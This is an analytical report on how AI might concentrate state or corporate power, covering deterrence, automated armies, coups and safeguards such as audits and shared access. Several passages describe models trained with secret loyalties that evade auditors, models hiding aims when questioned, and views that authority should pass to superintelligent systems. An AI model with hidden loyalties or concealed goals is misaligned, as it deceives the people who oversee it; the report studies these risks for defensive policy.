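The formula for how long a conquest takes to save as many lives as it took gives a rough idea of how much risk would be worth taking. Suppose that a bid for dominance adds a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, and otherwise succeeds. Its expected death toll is then 100 million. If success only prevented wars the size of the Second World War, at one every 161 years, the bid would need about 245 years to save that many people. If rivalry would otherwise bring a billion-death war just as often, it would need about 18 years. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the 10 percent is also invented.

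### Deterrence between AI rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think rivals would sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeded. Superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten other countries whether or not its makers controlled it. A worried government could begin with spying, move on to secret sabotage and open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists.

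They argue that the leader could not easily protect itself. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the work or threaten other targets. They therefore oppose a government project to build superintelligence first, since satellites would reveal it and China would not wait for the result. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means, place data centres far from cities and allow inspections. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such agreements and do not expect it to last for decades.

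The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but here a government would attack first, based on its own guess about how close a rival was to AI dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that the victim may mistake some sabotage for an ordinary technical failure, which limits the diplomatic damage. But sabotage can't deter anyone if no one recognises it as an attack. Destroying a data centre would also leave the researchers and their knowledge intact, so the attacker might have to strike again.

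The standoff could also become more dangerous over time. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible, and deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. A government that wanted to slow a rival would have to choose between bombing it and doing nothing.

Other proposals try to make a lead in AI less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in a RAND newsletter, rejects threats of attack in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In a 2026 RAND paper, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter a rival's AI weapons. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first, as does a country that keeps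 missiles on submarines. The strategy would also make dominance harder for anyone to achieve.

### Would machine armies make war cheaper?

A dominant power would need to enforce its peace, and robots would let it do so without losing soldiers. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) expects robot armies to make conflict more frequent and less decisive. States often fight because they disagree about who is stronger or who cares more about the outcome, and they find out by fighting. A government that risks only machines shows little about how much it would sacrifice, so its opponent has less reason to give in and the conflict drags on.

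Gartzke also expects attacks on civilians to become more tempting. If destroying robots doesn't hurt the enemy enough, each side will look for targets that do. An opponent too weak to defeat the machines may attack the population that sent them. By this reasoning, a dominant power could intervene constantly, lose little, and still not bring peace.

The evidence so far is mixed. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which Gartzke cites, went on for years without a decisive result. But both armies in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones and still lost very many soldiers, so partial automation has not kept deaths low. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, reports a survey experiment in which robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for an imagined intervention, while moral arguments had the largest effect. One experiment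 can't show how governments would behave, particularly those that pay little attention to public opinion.

Gartzke's argument also applies less well to a power strong enough to disarm its opponents completely. Whether AI will make any power that strong is uncertain. MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a notice of a RAND report, says the American military should use AI in ways that exploit large numbers and deception. If AI helps armies hide as much as it helps them search, the strongest power could not be confident of finding every enemy missile.

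### Three possible end states

In 2025 RAND described eight possible futures for human-level AI, and geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of them. In one, the United States dominates. In another, its rivals gain enough power for a second cold war. In the third, the world halts AI development after a large malfunction. The table compares dominance and rivalry with joint control, which is a broader form of agreement than a halt.

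| End state | War between states | Outside pressure on rulers |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | Ends if the power can disarm everyone; civil war may remain | Almost none on the dominant power |
| Several rivals | Remains possible; deterrence may prevent the largest wars | Survives, though rivals may also support tyrants |
| Agreed joint control | Less likely, if members comply and the agreement covers more than AI | Survives if states stay independent and don't protect one another's rulers |

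A dominant power could end war between states while a great deal of killing continued under its rule. Rome had no equal around the Mediterranean for centuries, but its generals repeatedly fought one another for the throne. An AI-controlled army might prevent civil wars, but it would also remove one of the last ways to overthrow a murderous ruler. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A ban on war would also forbid invasions like the one that drove out the Khmer Rouge, so it would protect smaller tyrants unless the dominant power was willing to stop them itself.

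If several rival powers remained, people could still flee from one to another or be rescued by one, but a very large war would also remain possible. During the Cold War, some people escaped one side's tyranny by fleeing to the other, but the superpowers also kept tyrants in office. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly but armed dictators and rebels in conflicts elsewhere that killed about ten million people, by Morris's estimate. Given the dispute over the post-1945 peace, the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that rivalry is safe.

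Joint control of AI might keep the peace without any state having to win the race. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides that would both gain from cooperating may each betray the other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, added shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a mathematical model of the race and found that they could create conditions for cooperation. Governments would still have to trust inspections. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected inspection before the Americans gave up their bombs. An agreement limited to AI would also leave armies, nuclear weapons and disputed borders in place.

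Such an agreement could also make rulers more secure at home. Members of the Concert of Europe consulted about disputes and also helped one another against revolution. Austria crushed a revolt in Naples in 1821, France restored the Spanish king's absolute power in 1823, and Russia helped Austria defeat the Hungarian revolution in 1849. Governments that jointly controlled the most powerful AI could do the same much more thoroughly, or refuse to shelter one another's opponents. Whether joint control restrained rulers would therefore depend on whether the governments stayed free to criticise one another and take in people who fled.

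## Judging three routes to concentrated power

AI could concentrate power in several ways, and each would leave different restraints on rulers. An elected government could automate its army and administration, a small group inside a company or government could take power, or a coalition of states could hold the strongest AI under agreed rules. The table applies the eight conditions to each case, assuming that AI and robots can do most of the work of soldiers and officials. "Holds" means the condition still gives rulers a reason to protect people or stops them doing harm. The entries are judgements, since no such government exists yet.

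| Condition | Elected government automates | Small group takes over | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income comes from ordinary people | Holds while people do most paid work | Fails if the group owns the machines | Holds while people do most paid work |
| 2. Rulers look far ahead | Holds through parties and laws | Unknown | Unknown; members may expect the agreement to collapse |
| 3. Rulers need many supporters | Holds while elections are fair | Fails | Unknown; depends on the members |
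| 4. People can leave or hide income | Holds for leaving | Unknown; the group may close the borders | Unknown; members may return fugitives |
| 5. Independent states exist | Holds | Holds unless the group can disarm them | Unknown; depends on who stays outside |
| 6. Courts and other bodies can block rulers | Holds at first | Fails | Unknown; depends on the members |
| 7. People can remove rulers or refuse orders | Elections hold; refusal by soldiers fails | Fails | Members can refuse one another; inside each, unknown |
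| 8. Rulers' beliefs are benign | Unknown; voters can change the rulers | Unknown; a few people's beliefs decide | Unknown; several governments have to agree |
| **Private violence** | Little change in safe countries, possibly a large fall in violent ones | Probably rises during the takeover, may fall later | Little change |
| **State killing** | Rare while elections are real | Highest risk | As likely as in the least restrained member |

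### What decides each case

An elected government that automates its military keeps most of the restraints at first, but it loses the soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order. Such soldiers mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of them avoided using force, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out. The legislators voted to end martial law within about three hours. Robots that obeyed only the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

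In a safe country, the gain from automation is too small to justify much of this risk. Suppose that automated policing halves homicide from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 people a year. By the earlier ledger, an extra 0.01 percent yearly chance of a mass killing of 5 percent of the population would cancel the gain. That is about 0.5 percent over fifty years, which equals a 5 percent chance that some leader uses the machines to seize power in that time, multiplied by a one-in-ten chance that he then kills on that scale. In a country where automation cut homicide from 30 to 1, the gain could offset nearly sixty times as much risk.

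Those probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out some benefits of an automated army. It may deter an invasion. Human soldiers sometimes overthrow elected governments, so a country with frequent coups might be safer with machines that actually obeyed the law.

If a small group takes over, elections, courts and soldiers who might disobey no longer constrain it. Its members' beliefs, which outsiders may know little about, then matter more than anything else. A head of government already has legal command of the army and would need only AI systems that follow his orders even when they break the law. People inside an AI company have no such authority, so they would probably have to hide their intentions until their systems were running in the army or the civil service. In either case, the group could trust few people to check whether the AI systems were obeying it, which would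 make it easier for the systems to pursue their own aims.

Such a group might still police the streets well. But Roth's and Harff's findings suggest that homicide and mass killing are both more likely around a violent change of power. A country with working courts also already has little private violence to remove.

A coalition's effects depend on who joins and whether the members protect one another's rulers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed a joint text on advanced AI in November. One was Bahrain, whose monarchy put down mass protests in 2011 after Saudi Arabia sent troops to support it. Governments that shared control of the strongest AI could also help one another put down protests.

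They could instead agree to cut off any member whose leaders seized power. Similar rules have a poor record. The African Union suspended Mali, Guinea and Niger after coups between 2020 and 2023, and the officers responsible stayed in power for years. NATO accepted Portugal, then a dictatorship, as a founding member and kept Greece in the alliance while colonels ruled the country from 1967 to 1974. A coalition that could switch off a member's AI would have much more leverage than the African Union, but it might be as reluctant as NATO to punish an ally it needed.

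### Safeguards in place of lost conditions

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar end their report on AI-enabled coups with recommendations for companies and governments. Most are meant to replace restraints that human staff and independent institutions used to provide.

Sharing access to AI would support the courts, legislatures and other bodies that can block a ruler. The report recommends that companies give several independent parties access to their strongest capabilities, so that no small group has sole access. A legislature with a model as good as the president's could check his lawyers' arguments or search his budget for a hidden programme. But sharing access fails if outsiders get much weaker models than insiders use.

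That gap already exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who told her that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at the companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A widening gap would be an early sign that shared access is failing, though outsiders can measure it only if the companies disclose what they have.

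Audits would help replace the colleagues who might notice a plot and report it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone deliberately gives a model, without disclosing it, to advance a particular actor's interests. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models that auditors miss when they can examine only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This description fits xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions. The company said the model had inferred that it should match its maker's views, so this may have been an accident.

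Auditors are getting some practice at finding hidden aims in AI models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not admit to when asked. In an earlier test at Anthropic, three teams that could study a model's internals and training data found its hidden aim, while a fourth that could only converse with it did not. It is therefore an early warning sign if a developer only lets auditors converse with its models. Even a good audit helps only if someone acts on the findings.

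AI systems that obey the law rather than one person would provide the check that soldiers now provide when they refuse unlawful orders. The obvious way for a ruler to remove that check is to retrain the systems, but a ruler can also change the law. El Salvador's legislature abolished presidential term limits by amending the constitution, so a system that followed the law would have had no legal grounds to refuse. An early sign that a government was trying to remove the check would be a request for a model without its usual refusals, or the use of a military model under rules that outsiders cannot read.

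Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one programmer or company to control a whole army. Suppose a plot succeeds only if every unit obeys. If each of 1,000 officers independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the plot has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of success. If a single model with the same 1 percent chance of refusing runs every unit, the plot has a 99 percent chance. With three suppliers whose models each independently have an even chance of refusing, it has a one in eight chance. The example exaggerates how safe human armies are, because real officers influence one another and a coup can survive a few refusals, but it shows how much the protection depends on whether the systems would refuse independently.

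Several suppliers may build on the same model, or the army may connect all the suppliers' machines to one command system. A government can also drop whichever supplier objects. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Contracts that shift steadily towards the most compliant company would be a bad sign.

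Legislators and judges can supply outside control only if they can enforce it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, cites James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who want power. Madison proposed giving each branch of government the means and the motive to resist the others. If government is automated, legislatures would probably need staff who can inspect the systems themselves, and the power to cut the systems' funding. Early signs of failure include the dismissal of judges (as in El Salvador in 2021) or inspectors, and an official refusal to disclose what instructions automated systems follow.

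Limits on military automation keep some human soldiers who could refuse orders, instead of trying to imitate that refusal in machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want to ensure that no single official can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A government could use machines at sea and on its frontiers and keep human soldiers in the capital. Competition is the main threat to such limits. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies use them first. The limits can also become a formality, as human review of Lavender's targets in Gaza reportedly did. They should be judged by how many people would have to cooperate for someone to occupy the capital by force.

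These safeguards mostly make it harder to seize power or to misuse it unnoticed. None of them gives a ruler a financial reason to value people whose work he no longer needs, or makes his beliefs less dangerous. They would therefore do the most good for an elected government that adopted them before it automated, and very little once a small group had taken over.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

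In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should let AI make decisions for them at all. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They think that if AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, replied that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called the idea terrible.

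Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He also would not trade legitimacy for security, which amounts to rejecting Hobbes's bargain however many lives it might save.

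Amodei separated governing, which he thinks AI should not do, from tasks such as driving or designing a drug, where he sees large benefits in many cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he also accepted that companies may need to limit how freely AI builds the next generation of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. That remark is compatible with his later position if he meant tasks like driving, but Mills also cites his suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources, which is much closer to governing.

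The distinction is useful but hard to apply to an administration. If a government automated one task after another, such as choosing whom to audit, whom to arrest and who gets a hospital bed, AI could end up governing without anyone having decided that it should. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a more practical test, under which delegation does not amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. A self-driving car easily passes this test, but an army that no longer has enough trained soldiers to do without its machines may not.

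"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. A dictator with an obedient robot army would satisfy the phrase. In a reply quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accused rivals of repeating such slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". His own appeal to legitimate democratic processes addresses this problem better, since it rules out control by a dictator as well as by a machine. But all these executives sell increasingly autonomous systems, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would use power if they had it.

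### Concentration or misuse

Voluntary agreement has got as far as the Paris text, usually known as the Paris Call. Nine companies signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both promises could help against a secret takeover, since the first covers models the public never sees and the second gives people a way to report a plot.

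But the developers would control the shutdown, so it would help if a model escaped their control but not if they misused it. They promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text never mentions armies or coups. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the agreement is weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries had separately called in September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign that appeal. Nothing yet resembles a coalition that holds the strongest AI jointly.

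People who worry about misuse fear giving too many people access. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right that their strongest models can't safely be released, then giving everyone access would protect the public from a tyrant but also let murderers use those models. Keeping the models inside the companies avoids that danger but creates the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. It may also be unsafe, as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged, because a model can do harm during training or internal use.

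The two worries conflict less if access is limited to several institutions. Suppose, following Bostrom's guess, that one person in a million would use a sufficiently dangerous model to kill on a huge scale. A group of 1,000 legislators, judges, inspectors and their staff would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including at least one such person, compared with about 63 percent for a million members of the public. Sharing a model with several institutions therefore adds far less danger than releasing it to everyone, and it still breaks a monopoly.

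The risk of theft changes this assessment somewhat, because it rises with the number of copies. If each of five organisations storing a copy has a 2 percent chance of losing it to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is almost 10 percent. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the only copy and letting the others use it over a network, but the developer could then cut off their access in the crisis they needed it for.

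Anthropic tried a limited version of sharing in 2026, when it withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release to guard against misuse. It gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access so they could look for weaknesses in important software before criminals had similar tools. But Anthropic chose the partners, so a private company decided who could defend themselves first. A legislature or court could set the criteria instead, although a government that controlled the list could leave its opponents off it.
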